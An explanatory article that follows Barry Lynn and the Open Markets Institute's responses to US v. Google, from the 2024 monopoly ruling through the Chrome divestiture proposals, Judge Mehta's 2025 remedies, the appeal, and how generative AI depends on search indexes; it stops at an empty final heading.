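# Barry Lynn on the US v. Google search case, its remedies and generative AI

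## The search case and Lynn's response to the 2024 ruling

Barry Lynn is the executive director of the Open Markets Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies. In the antitrust case *United States v. Google LLC*, the Justice Department and a large group of states accused Google of illegally keeping its monopoly in internet search. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had broken the law. Google is now appealing that ruling. Lynn was not a party to the case, but he had been calling for American action against Google since before the government sued.

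### Lynn and Google before the case

Lynn became interested in monopolies after a 1999 earthquake in Taiwan stopped the foundries that made most of the world's semiconductors, and plants across the United States shut down for lack of parts (Lynn, 2017, *I Criticized Google. It Got Me Fired. That's Corporate Power*). By 2017 he was running the Open Markets program at New America, a think tank that had received more than $21 million from Google, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017).

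On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, then about $2.7 billion, for using its search engine to give its own comparison shopping service an illegal advantage (*Antitrust*, 2017). Lynn congratulated the regulators the same day in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds the European Commission's Finding Against Google*. He also wanted American enforcers to go further than a fine and "cleanly separate ownership of the network" from ownership of whatever is sold over it, as he said they had in the Microsoft case of the late 1990s. That precedent is weaker than Lynn suggested. A trial judge ordered Microsoft split in two, but an appeals court threw out the order in 2001 and the company stayed whole.

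Within days Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, told Lynn that his whole team would have to leave. The two sides have never agreed on why. According to Fortune (2017), Lynn said Google had specifically threatened to withdraw its funding because of the statement. Slaughter called the claim that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". Hackett (2017), in *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, quoted her as saying the split happened because Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". A Google spokesperson denied that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had ever threatened the money. She did not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but said that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things".

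Slaughter's own emails are the best evidence, and they partly count against her. In one, quoted in The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017), she mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and urged Lynn to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". This shows that she was thinking about Google's money, but not that Google asked for anything. New America also published only her half of the correspondence.

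Lynn made good use of the publicity. "We've been martyr-ized," he told The Intercept, and predicted that the group would grow. By mid-September the team had become the Open Markets Institute, led by Lynn. Morris (2017) judged him a shrewd publicist and possibly a man of principle in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*.

### What Mehta found in August 2024

A company can lawfully hold a monopoly in the United States if it gained it through a better product, shrewder management or luck. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits a company from gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting rivals out. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that Google held a monopoly and had protected it by exclusionary means, but not that Google had first gained it unlawfully.

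The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. Another 38 states and territories filed their own suit two months later, and Mehta tried the two cases together between September and November 2023. A year after his 2024 ruling, he restated his conclusions in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the remedy. Its opening page repeats the ruling's best-known line: "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly."

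Mehta first decided which markets to examine. One was general search services, meaning search engines such as Google and Bing that answer queries from an index of the whole web. Another was general search text advertising, the paid listings that look much like ordinary results. He held that Google had monopoly power in both markets in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) gives Google's market shares. The brief is a party's document, but it takes those figures from Mehta's opinion, with page citations.

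| Share of US search queries | All devices | Mobile devices |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | 80% | not given |
| Google, 2020 | nearly 90% | nearly 95% |
| Bing | 6% | 1.3% |

On those figures Google handles about fifteen queries for every one that reaches Bing. On phones the ratio is more like seventy to one.

Mehta then examined Google's contracts with distributors, the companies whose browsers and devices bring users to a search engine. Google was paying them more than $26 billion a year. Apple and Mozilla made Google the default search engine in their browsers, so people used it unless they changed the setting. Android phone makers signed agreements covering Google's mobile apps, and Mehta held that these were exclusive in practice. Separate deals gave phone makers and wireless carriers a share of Google's revenue and made the exclusivity explicit.

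Google's default agreements did not stop anyone from visiting Bing, and Google argues in its appeal that a contract cannot be exclusive if it leaves a partner free to deal with rivals. Mehta found that default placement is the most efficient way to reach people who search, and that Google had shut rivals out of it. He estimated that the agreements closed roughly half of the search market to competitors.

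Losing half the market would hurt any business, but in search the damage compounds because the product improves with use. If many people type the same query and most of them skip the top result and click the fourth, the search engine has evidence that the fourth is better and can move it up. Records of queries and clicks also help the engine decide which sites to crawl (visit and copy) and which common questions its index needs to cover. Better results attract more users, who bring in more advertising revenue. Google can spend that revenue on engineering or on buying more default placement, which brings in more queries.

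A rival without the queries has less data, so its results are worse, it earns less, and it cannot outbid Google for the placement that would bring in the data. Mehta wrote that the agreements persistently widened the "data moat" around Google. They also deterred newcomers, with investors treating search as a "no fly zone", a phrase the U.S. Department of Justice quotes from the ruling.

Mehta ruled against Google because long-term contracts had kept rivals from the data they needed to improve, so nobody could find out how well they might have done. He accepted part of the objection that Google, which already had 80% of queries in 2009, may simply have been the better search engine. He agreed that a competitor's failure to gain share does not by itself make a company's conduct exclusionary. But he rejected Google's defence that the agreements improved the product for users and encouraged competition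 in related markets.

The reasoning about advertising was similar. Because so much of the market was closed to rivals, Google could raise the price of text ads without meaningful competitive constraint and let their quality slip, while rivals had less revenue to reinvest.

Google won on several points. Mehta found no monopoly in search advertising as a whole, a wider market in which Google faces more competition. Before the trial, he had dismissed the states' claim that Google harmed competition by restricting the visibility of specialized services, such as travel and restaurant sites, in its results. He also rejected a claim about a tool for managing ad campaigns and declined to make any finding about Google's intent. The remaining violation concerned distribution, because Google paid to be the default search engine and those payments kept competitors small.

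### Lynn's reading of the ruling

Lynn responded in a short statement, which appears in full in the Open Markets Institute's *Judge Confirms Google Violated Antitrust Law by Monopolizing Online Search*. He called the decision "a historic win for our antitrust enforcers and internet users everywhere" and predicted similar results from a second federal trial of Google, due to open that September. He described that trial as being about search advertising, but it was about the software that places display ads on publishers' websites. Google lost that case in April 2025, as Lynn had predicted.

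Much of Lynn's statement is ordinary antitrust argument. He wrote that Google had used its dominance to "control and torpedo competitors" and to stifle innovation and choice. But he also wrote that Google's violations had given it "near-total control" over how people pass on trustworthy news and information. He described search as one of "our communications systems" and said that Big Tech's control of those systems had harmed democracies.

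Lynn's claim is broader than the one Mehta upheld. The case covered the markets for search services and search text ads, and the court found that Google had harmed rival search engines, advertisers and users. None of the liability findings concerns news as such. Lynn's inference has some basis, since handling almost 90% of search queries gives a company a great deal of influence over which articles people find. But people also get news from television, social media and publishers' own sites, and the case did not supply the evidence needed to support "near-total". Lynn seems to see the legal finding as a means of addressing his main concern about a search monopoly, which is less the price of ads than one company's position between the public and what it reads.

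Courtney Radsch, who directs the institute's Center for Journalism and Liberty, supported the news industry in a separate statement in the same release. Unlike Lynn, she named specific bills, arguing that the ruling showed why publishers needed California's AB 886 and the federal Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which both aimed to get large platforms to pay for news.

Lynn closed by saying that if the country rebuilt its antitrust authorities, acted boldly in court and enforced the rules it already had, it could begin to undo the damage and "prevent further harm in the next phase of technological change with AI". He did not explain how a search monopoly would lead to power over AI. He also asked for no particular remedy and left out the 2017 demand to separate Google's network from its other products, though within months the government would ask Mehta to make Google sell its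 Chrome browser.

The 2024 ruling gave little support to Lynn's connection between search and generative AI. No witness at the 2023 trial had testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, and before the trial Mehta had thrown out the part of the government's case about Google's voice assistant. At the remedies hearing in April 2025, however, the first witness presented AI as an emerging competitor to search. Whether Lynn was right to connect the two depends a good deal on how much AI products need a search index.

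### Where AI products depend on a search index

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. This makes it fluent but leaves two weaknesses, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called recency and factuality. The model has no information from after the date of its training data, and retraining takes weeks or months. Mehta gave the example of a model with data up to October 2024, which could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. When a model lacks a fact, it may also produce a plausible falsehood, which engineers call a hallucination.

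Grounding is the usual fix. The software turns the user's question into a query for a search engine, and the model writes its answer from the text of the pages that come back, often with links. A grounded model can answer questions about this morning's news, and it makes fewer things up. But a Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat the search results they receive as fact, so poor results lead to poor answers.

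AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, depend completely on Google's search index because they summarize search results. When a person enters a query, Google Search finds results as usual, and for some queries a version of Gemini then writes a summary of them for the top of the page.

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app need a search index only some of the time. Their models can produce poems, code and pictures without one, and can answer many settled questions of fact from their training. The assistants need an index for recent events, obscure facts and anything a user may want to check against a source. That need is likely to grow as companies build assistants that carry out tasks. An OpenAI witness described a future "super assistant" that could find and buy a pair of shoes, and said that search was a necessary part of the plan.

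Web crawling also matters earlier, when developers train a model. Google trains Gemini partly on a collection drawn from its store of web pages. An internal document from the case describes the main part of that store as the public pages that Google's crawler has visited in the last few months. The same document describes Common Crawl, an outside collection of about three billion pages, as much smaller.

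Google built a system called FastSearch for grounding. It retrieves fewer documents than the full search engine, so it returns results faster but with some loss of quality. Other companies can pay to ground their models on Google's results through its cloud service, Vertex AI. They receive information from the results but not the ranked list itself, a limit that Google says protects its intellectual property. The Gemini app also uses Vertex but gets more from it than outside customers can, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

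## The proposals to sell Chrome and limit Google's use of AI, 2024 to 2025

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law, but he did not yet decide what the company would have to change. American courts usually decide remedies separately, after each side has proposed its own. A conduct remedy changes how a company behaves, while a structural remedy makes it sell or separate part of itself. The Justice Department wanted both, and it considered AI from the start. In an October 2024 outline reported by Fortune (2024), it wrote that AI was "not a substitute for general search" but would probably become an important feature of the industry.

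### What the government asked for

The Department of Justice and the states filed their full proposal on November 20, 2024. They revised it on March 7, 2025, less than two months after Donald Trump returned to office. The department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) describes the first version, and its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explains the changes.

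| Subject | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Google must sell it | No change |
| Android | Google may sell it at once, or follow conduct rules and face a sale if they fail | Google must follow conduct rules and faces a sale if they fail |
| Payments to distributors | Ban on payments for search placement | Same ban, but Google may pay Apple for things unrelated to search |
| Search data | Google must share it with rivals | Same duty, in more detail |
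| Stakes in AI rivals | Google must sell them within six months and buy no more | Google may keep them but must give notice of new ones |
| Publishers' content | Publishers may opt out of indexing, AI training and AI-written answers | No change |

The data-sharing rules were meant to reduce the advantage Google gained from handling far more queries than its rivals. Google would have to give rivals access to parts of its search index at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying that access. It would also have to give them data on its users and ads, free, for ten years. A syndication licence would let rivals show Google's results for searches made in the United States while they built something better.

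Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that no single remedy would be enough, but that the licence would help his company catch up on less common queries. Montoya (2025), in *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial*, quoted him as saying that an index built from scratch would cost "upwards of a billion dollars" and take many years. With a licence, he said, a small company could win users first and pay for an index with the revenue from them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objected that so much sharing would let competitors reverse-engineer its search engine. It is also unclear whether a rival with cheap access to Google's results would build its own index.

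Google had offered to give up exclusive contracts but wanted to keep paying for default placement. The department wanted to ban the search payments altogether because it thought they had frozen the market for more than a decade. The ban was meant to help rival search engines, but it could have ruined Firefox, one of the few independent browsers, because its maker, Mozilla, relied on Google for most of its funding. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) put Google's share of that funding at roughly 86%, or $510 million in 2021–22.

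The largest change in March was to drop the November proposal's ban on Google holding any stake in a rival "query-based AI product", roughly an AI service that answers users' questions. The department said evidence gathered since November pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences" for AI. It still worried that Google could use its money to gain influence over AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of new deals to give it time to review them.

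The law firm Mintz (2025) read the retreat as the first concrete sign that the Trump department would supervise AI less closely than the Biden department had. That is plausible, but the new officials still demanded the sale of Chrome, a substantial intervention. In *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, Kate Brennan (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, regretted the loss of a requirement she called "bold and necessary". Notice is a much weaker tool. Mogin Law pointed out in *Government Attorneys Continue Call for Google to Divest Chrome* that the ticketing company Live Nation had accepted a similar duty in 2010 and was still back in court over its conduct.

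### How selling Chrome was meant to work

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, but it pays nobody for the default in Chrome because it owns the browser. A payment ban would give Apple, Mozilla and Samsung a reason to consider other search engines, but Chrome would still send its users to Google. The ban would therefore leave many searches unaffected, since the Department of Justice estimated that more than 30% of search queries pass through Chrome. According to figures Mogin Law used, Chrome had 53% of the US browser market in March 2025 and Safari had 30%.

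After a sale, the new owner would choose which search engine handled searches typed into Chrome's address bar. It could make a deal with Bing or DuckDuckGo or install its own, and the payment ban would stop Google from paying to become the default again. A rival that became the default would immediately gain users and their data. The November proposal would also have barred Google from the browser market for five years, so that it could not build another Chrome.

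One alternative to a sale was to let Google keep Chrome but forbid it to favour its own search engine there. The department explained its doubts about such rules most fully when discussing Android, where it said Google had "myriad obvious and not-so-obvious ways" to favour its own search products. A court would have to spend years looking for them all, while Google would still have a motive to find new ones. An owner without Google's search business would not have that motive. Mogin Law similarly argued that structural remedies spare enforcers from acting as permanent regulators, and that the conduct rules in the Microsoft case did very little to change the market for operating systems.

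But the department was willing to try conduct rules on Android first, partly because it expected strong objections to an immediate sale. It relied on United Shoe Machinery, in which a court began with mild remedies and, after they failed, the Supreme Court told it in 1968 to consider a breakup. If rules were worth trying on Android, it is harder to argue that they could never have worked for Chrome.

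Courtney Radsch welcomed the November filing on behalf of the Open Markets Institute. In *CJL Weighs in on the DOJ’s Final Proposed Remedies for Google Search*, she said that owning Chrome and Android had made it easier for Google to monopolize search, and that structural separation was "an effective and necessary measure" to prevent Google from doing so again. The proposed separation was similar in spirit to Lynn's 2017 demand that Google's network and the products sold over it have different owners, but it was much more modest, because a sale of Chrome would have left Google's search engine, advertising business, YouTube and AI models under the same owner.

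### The letter from the Center for Journalism and Liberty

Radsch's Center for Journalism and Liberty had sent the department its own letter on November 19, 2024, going by the date on the Open Markets Institute's *The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Urges DOJ* (2024). The government filed its proposal the next day, so the letter can have had little effect on it. The Open Markets Institute lists five requests in the letter.

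The center supported the sale of Chrome, Android and the Play Store, Google's shop for Android apps. It also asked for remedies to address Google's use of its stock of data, much of it private or under copyright, to train AI models and to ground their answers in search results. The center raised an older complaint about Accelerated Mobile Pages, a format for fast-loading pages that Google had promoted to publishers, and asked the department to stop Google from giving less visibility to publishers who refused such schemes.

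The center's remaining two requests went beyond anything the government sought. One was for an opt-in rule, which would require Google to get publishers' consent before training AI on their work. The department had proposed an opt-out, under which Google could use an article unless its publisher objected. The difference matters most to small publishers, who may not find the opt-out setting or know that it exists. It also affects what publishers are paid, because a company that needs permission has a reason to pay for it.

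Publishers have little power to refuse Google anything, since they let it copy their pages in return for readers from search. The center therefore also wanted publishers to be protected from retaliation, such as being ranked lower in the results. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a trade group for publishers, discussed search indexing and model training as separate uses of its members' content in an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

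The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected even to the milder opt-out, saying that no other AI company would face the same restriction. That is a good objection to the opt-in rule too, because if training without consent is wrong, it is wrong for every developer, and a judgment against Google cannot bind OpenAI. The center's better argument was that publishers can refuse OpenAI without losing their search traffic.

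The other request was to destroy algorithms and AI models trained on data that Google had obtained through its monopoly. Lawyers call it disgorgement when a court makes a wrongdoer give up what it gained. Deleting only the data would still leave Google with models that had learned from it, because training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model and engineers cannot afterwards pick out the part that came from a particular set of records.

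The department also wanted to deny Google the fruits of its violation, but it proposed to share the data with rivals and leave the models alone. The center's approach had a serious practical problem, because somebody would have to decide which data was tainted. Google was already dominant in 2009, and nobody had proved that it won that position illegally. Karina Montoya, a senior reporter at the center, came close to conceding this in Lima-Strong's *Taking Stock of the Google Search Remedies Trial* (2025). She saw Google's bargaining power as an ill-gotten fruit of its monopoly, but said it was "very hard to point to exactly when the monopoly started". A court that could not separate the tainted data from the rest would risk destroying much lawful work as well.

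The March revision adopted neither request. In the Open Markets Institute's *Trump DOJ Advances Google Chrome Divestiture Remedy*, Radsch said she was "disappointed" that the department had not pushed for "a more aggressive disgorgement of improperly obtained data" and would not pursue an opt-in rule. She welcomed the proposed sale of Chrome and the possible sale of Android. She was less troubled than Brennan by the decision to drop the AI sales, and thought the notice requirement showed that the department saw a need for "special vigilance" in such a concentrated industry.

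### Whether the law allowed a sale, or required one

ITIF mainly objected that Google's ownership of Chrome had nothing to do with the offence. The department had not alleged, and Mehta had not found, that Google used its browser business to benefit its search business. The illegal conduct was in its contracts with other companies. Joseph Coniglio, ITIF's director of antitrust and innovation, told Montoya that the case concerned how Google had kept a monopoly, not how it got one. He thought the government would have to meet a higher legal standard to win a breakup. Google is among ITIF's funders, as Lima-Strong's programme disclosed, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

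ITIF was right on the narrow point, because owning Chrome was not a violation. But in his 2024 ruling, Mehta described Chrome's default setting as a "market reality" that narrowed rivals' routes to users. The contracts he condemned also required Android phone makers to install Chrome and put Google's search widget on the home screen.

The government replied that a remedy may reach beyond the illegal act. At the trial its lead lawyer, Daniel Dahlquist, said that if the court banned only the old practices and left their consequences in place, the plaintiffs would have "won a lawsuit but lost a cause", a phrase that goes back to a 1947 Supreme Court opinion. Montoya made the economic argument to Coniglio, saying that Google could not have built up its scale without wide distribution through Chrome and other browsers, and that rivals had lacked that scale.

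Daniel Hanley, the institute's senior legal analyst, went further on August 17, 2025, after the trial and before Mehta's decision. In *Antitrust Liability Obligates Structural Change*, published in The Sling, he argued that once a court finds a monopolist liable, it has a duty to restructure the company. The Supreme Court passages he quoted don't establish that duty. One, from 1944, concerns cases in which "the creation of the combination is itself the violation", and nobody had found that Google broke the law by creating Chrome. Another requires courts to order "relief effective to redress the violations", without specifying whether that relief must be structural. Hanley also wrote that judges have "expansive discretion" over remedies, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to choose a structural one.

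Hanley argued more convincingly against the claim that the law disfavours breakups. Herbert Hovenkamp, a prominent antitrust scholar, had written that simple injunctions are often best and should be considered first. In response, Hanley cited cases in which the Supreme Court had called bans on particular conduct "cumbersome" and warned that judges are "ill suited" to running them. Those cases support Mehta's power to order a sale if he thought one necessary.

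### The remedies trial

Mehta heard evidence from April 21 to May 9, 2025, according to Google (2025). In the first week, witnesses from OpenAI, Yahoo and the AI search company Perplexity said they would like to buy Chrome. Yahoo's witness said it would make its own search engine the default. The testimony helped the government show that Chrome would find a buyer, but it also suggested that the next owner might favour its own products much as Google had. Although Perplexity had expressed interest in buying Chrome, it published a blog post opposing the breakup on the day its executive testified.

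The two sides also disagreed about whether Chrome could survive on its own. Parisa Tabriz, who manages Chrome at Google, said that Google wrote about 90% of the browser's open-source code. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for the government, thought a separation was feasible. A buyer would have to take over Google's share of the work, but a well-funded one might manage it.

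Google's defenders argued that AI had made the whole case outdated. The Reason Foundation's *Proposed antitrust remedies for Google ignore the impact of AI* noted that people were asking chatbots many of their questions, which few had expected when the government sued in 2020. Its best evidence was an Apple executive's trial testimony on May 7 that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in more than 20 years. Google's shares dropped 7% on the news. Coniglio saw no need for the court to help AI companies, since OpenAI had already beaten Google to a deal to supply Apple's AI features.

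Supporters of the remedies drew the opposite lesson from the rise of AI. On the trial's second day, the American Economic Liberties Project's *US v. Google Remedies Day 1* (2025) argued that ending the search monopoly was critical to fair competition in generative AI as well. Montoya reported evidence that Google was repeating its old method. Since January it had been paying Samsung what the government called "an enormous amount of money" to preload the Gemini app. Before the 2024 ruling, it had been preparing contracts that would have required phone makers to install Gemini, as they already had to install Chrome. A Google executive replied that new agreements let phone makers install rival assistants too, but the government showed that Google had amended the old ones only a week before the trial.

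The fall in Safari searches was evidence that Google's position could weaken even without a breakup, but it did not show that new companies could reach users on fair terms. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, testified that some phone carriers could not preload Perplexity's app because of their obligations to Google. Without the trial, he said, carriers "wouldn't even be having conversations with us".

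Closing arguments took place on May 30, and Mehta planned to rule by August.

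## The refusal to break up Google and the appeal, 2025 to 2026

Judge Mehta ruled on remedies on September 2, 2025. He declined to break up Google and let it keep paying distributors, but he restricted what it could demand in return and ordered it to share some of its search data. The rules last six years. Google had asked for three and the plaintiffs for up to ten.

### What Mehta ordered and what he refused

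The contract rules cover Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google can still pay Samsung to preload any of them, but it cannot stop Samsung from offering a rival product or make payment conditional on keeping a placement for more than a year. It also cannot withhold the Play Store from a phone maker that leaves out Gemini, or pay for one app only if the phone maker takes another. Google's proposal had covered Gemini, so the two sides agreed that a ban on exclusive deals should extend to AI.

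Google must also give "Qualified Competitors" access to part of its search index and to data on how people use its results. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete with search engines. Qualified Competitors can also license Google's search results and text ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave these reasons for turning down other requests:

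| What the plaintiffs wanted | Why Mehta refused |
|---|---|
| Sale of Chrome, and possibly of Android later | Google did not use them to impose an illegal restraint |
| Ban on payments for placement | It would harm distributors, related markets and consumers |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | They had not been shown to help competition, and courts should avoid dictating product design |
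| More choice for publishers over Google's use of their content | It had no connection to the violation and was too regulatory |
| Notice of new investments in AI companies | It had no connection to the violation |
| Ban on retaliation | It was too vague |

The Center for Journalism and Liberty lost completely on the publisher issue. Mehta refused to order the opt-in rule it had requested, or even an opt-out, and he dropped the notice requirement, which Courtney Radsch had welcomed.

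### Mehta's reasoning

Mehta wrote that the plaintiffs had "overreached" in seeking the divestiture of Chrome and Android. His reason was close to ITIF's objection that the illegal conduct lay in Google's contracts. This reasoning is stronger for Chrome than for Android, because Google's bargaining power with Android phone makers came from the Play Store, which they could hardly do without. Google's control of Android therefore had more to do with the violation than Mehta suggested.

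Mehta thought generative AI "may yet prove to be" a game changer, although no new company had entered the search market and no existing rival had taken share from Google. That possibility persuaded him to extend the contract rules and data sharing to AI products. He wrote that the remedies hearing had been partly about keeping Google's dominance in search from carrying over into generative AI, which is roughly the danger Lynn had raised in August 2024.

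But AI also made Mehta reluctant to do more. He said courts should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility", and that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte".

The payment ban seems to have been a harder decision. According to passages that the U.S. Department of Justice quotes from his opinion, Mehta thought a ban could bring "a much-needed thaw" to the search market, and he recognised that without one, distributors would have a reason to stay with Google because it could pay more. But he expected a ban to deprive distributors of income they could have spent on new products, and he worried about its effect on the price and quality of phones and browsers. He cited a study that found a ban would cut Google's market share significantly but leave consumers worse off, at least at first, because most of them prefer Google.

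Google has more money than its competitors, but Mehta reasoned that AI had changed the market, which gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution". Hope is a weak basis for the decision, and he said he might revisit the ban later.

### Lynn's verdict on the judges

Lynn responded the same day in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025). He called the judge's 2024 ruling "legally sound and morally courageous", but said enforcing the law had apparently been more than the judge "could stomach". He described the new order as a "slap on the wrist" that did nothing to right Google's wrongs, and called on the Justice Department and the states to appeal.

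"Nothing" is too strong. The department also considers the decree inadequate, but it calls the data-sharing and syndication orders important, and Google is trying hard to get rid of them. Lynn's complaint makes more sense given his accusation that Google robbed Americans of the right to read, watch and buy what they want without being manipulated. Sharing data with Bing would do little about that unless many people changed search engines. But the court had not found Google liable for manipulating anyone.

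Lynn also quoted Mehta's phrase "incredibly messy and highly risky" as if it applied to selling any part of Google. The plaintiffs had asked for much less, so Mehta did not need to consider other ways of dividing the company.

In the separate advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break up Google. She had ruled in April 2025 that Google illegally forced publishers to use its ad-management tool to get access to its ad exchange, but in an opinion released on September 16, 2026, she declined to order the sale of either. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal enforcers had now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company.

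Sandeep Vaheesan, Lynn's colleague at Open Markets, criticised both judges the next day in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). He wrote that they had recognised Google's improper methods but declined to take away its "competitive weapons". He also dismissed Mehta's concern for distributors, arguing that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would "surely manage just fine" without large payments from Google. That is probably true of those three, but Mozilla, which he did not mention in that passage, is a harder case because Google has supplied most of its funding.

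Hendrix (2026) asked Lynn in a podcast interview that October, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, whether he still thought the two remedies decisions were acts of cowardice. Lynn said he did, and that the judges had "chickened out". He had some sympathy for them, as two people working alone who had to decide what to do with "the biggest corporation in human history" while surrounded by an "echo chamber" Google had created.

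He nevertheless called the cases "a huge victory in many respects". Nine or ten years earlier, he said, people had laughed at the idea of suing Google and laughed harder at the idea of winning. He compared the company to Gulliver, tied down by many small people. He believed the litigation had kept Google from making a series of disruptive acquisitions. He may be right, but this is hard to test because nobody outside Google knows which deals it would otherwise have attempted.

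The other guest, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, put less of the blame on the judges. He thought enforcers had focused on proving that Google broke the law and had not brought in enough engineers to prepare for the remedies. When Google said that separating its systems was nearly impossible, the government had no well-prepared reply. Kshirsagar found this odd at a time when Google was advertising how well Gemini could rewrite code.

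Lynn agreed with "basically everything" in this and said the department "did not do a good job of explaining how easy this could be". He attributed the failure partly to the change of administration. He said Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division under Biden, might have got a different result, and described the Trump department as "so chaotic".

It is hard to hold both views fully. If the government never showed the judges that a separation was practical, their refusal to order one looks more like caution than cowardice. Better engineering evidence might not have saved the Chrome proposal either, because James Mickens had already testified for the government that Chrome could be separated, and Mehta's main objection was legal.

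### What the government is appealing

Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and both sides appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The government's cross-appeal is much narrower than the appeal Lynn had called for. The government argues only that Mehta was wrong to reject the payment ban without first deciding whether his other remedies would restore competition. It does not seek the sale of Chrome or Android.

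Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argued for independent ownership of Chrome in an amicus brief, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). But appeals courts seldom take up an issue that only an outside group has raised.

The U.S. Department of Justice bases its argument on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company DuPont, which had acquired stock illegally. The trial judge in that case refused to order DuPont to sell the stock because a sale would hurt innocent stockholders, and instead chose a milder remedy that changed who could vote the shares. The Supreme Court rejected that remedy and required a sale. The department reads the decision to mean that a judge in a government antitrust case must first work out which remedies would restore competition. The judge may consider who else might get hurt only if more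 than one remedy would do so.

The department says Mehta considered the harm to distributors without deciding whether his decree would work. It says the decree leaves in place two problems he identified in his 2024 ruling. Apple's share of Google's search revenue had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and Google is still allowed to pay it. Google also keeps the profits from its monopoly and can spend them on the next round of default placements. The department replies that the study of consumers did not measure the long-run benefits of competition.

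This argument is strong, largely because much of it comes from Mehta himself, who acknowledged that going without a ban "could blunt the effectiveness" of his other remedies. The DuPont case also fits the payment ban better than a sale of Chrome, because Google's payments, unlike its ownership of Chrome, were part of the violation.

The appeals court could still decide that Mehta implicitly found the remedies as a whole good enough, especially as he left room to reconsider. Even if the government wins, the result might not be a ban, because the alleged error is that Mehta skipped a question, and the court could send the case back for him to answer it.

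### The Open Markets brief

The Open Markets Institute filed an amicus brief supporting the government in August 2026. Tara Pincock, the institute's policy counsel, wrote the brief, and *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* summarises her argument. Pincock argues that Google's payments for default placement work as exclusive dealing and deny rivals meaningful access to users, because Google can pay far more than any competitor. In her view, Mehta's order does not solve the problem if Google can "keep writing the same checks that built it".

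A richer company can win without an exclusive contract. Suppose a browser has one million users, and Google would earn $50 a year in advertising from each of them, while a smaller rival would earn $30. The rival can offer the browser's maker at most $30 million a year, which would leave it no profit. Google can offer $31 million and keep $19 million. The browser's maker is free to choose the rival each year, but it always chooses Google, which continues to collect data from a million people's searches.

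If a court banned Google's payments, the rival might win the default for $10 million. The rival would get the users and their data, but the browser's maker would receive $21 million a year less, the kind of harm that worried Mehta. The maker might also choose Google without being paid if it thought users would otherwise abandon the browser.

According to Google (2026), Microsoft offered Apple all the advertising revenue from searches if Apple made Bing the default. Apple still expected to earn less than it would with Google, because it thought users would leave Bing for Google and because Google made more from each search.

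It matters a great deal why Google can earn $50 in the example when its rival can earn only $30. Google would say that it has a better search engine and better advertising technology, while Pincock would say that it shut rivals out of the data they needed to catch up. Mehta found some truth in both explanations. Pincock's statement that Google's dominance "was purchased" leaves out Mehta's finding that Google had also hired skilled engineers, kept innovating and made shrewd decisions. Mehta did not calculate how much of Google's advantage came from the illegal contracts.

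Pincock also urged the court to reject the idea that dominant technology companies deserve lighter antitrust scrutiny. She said her main concern was to restore competition before Google's search monopoly became an AI monopoly. But when the institute announced the brief, it limited itself to the payments and did not repeat Lynn's demand for a breakup.

Others made much the same case. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) argued that Google was now buying its way to dominance in AI and called for a ban on payments for default status. State enforcers argued in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that without a ban, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct.

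### Google's case for reversal

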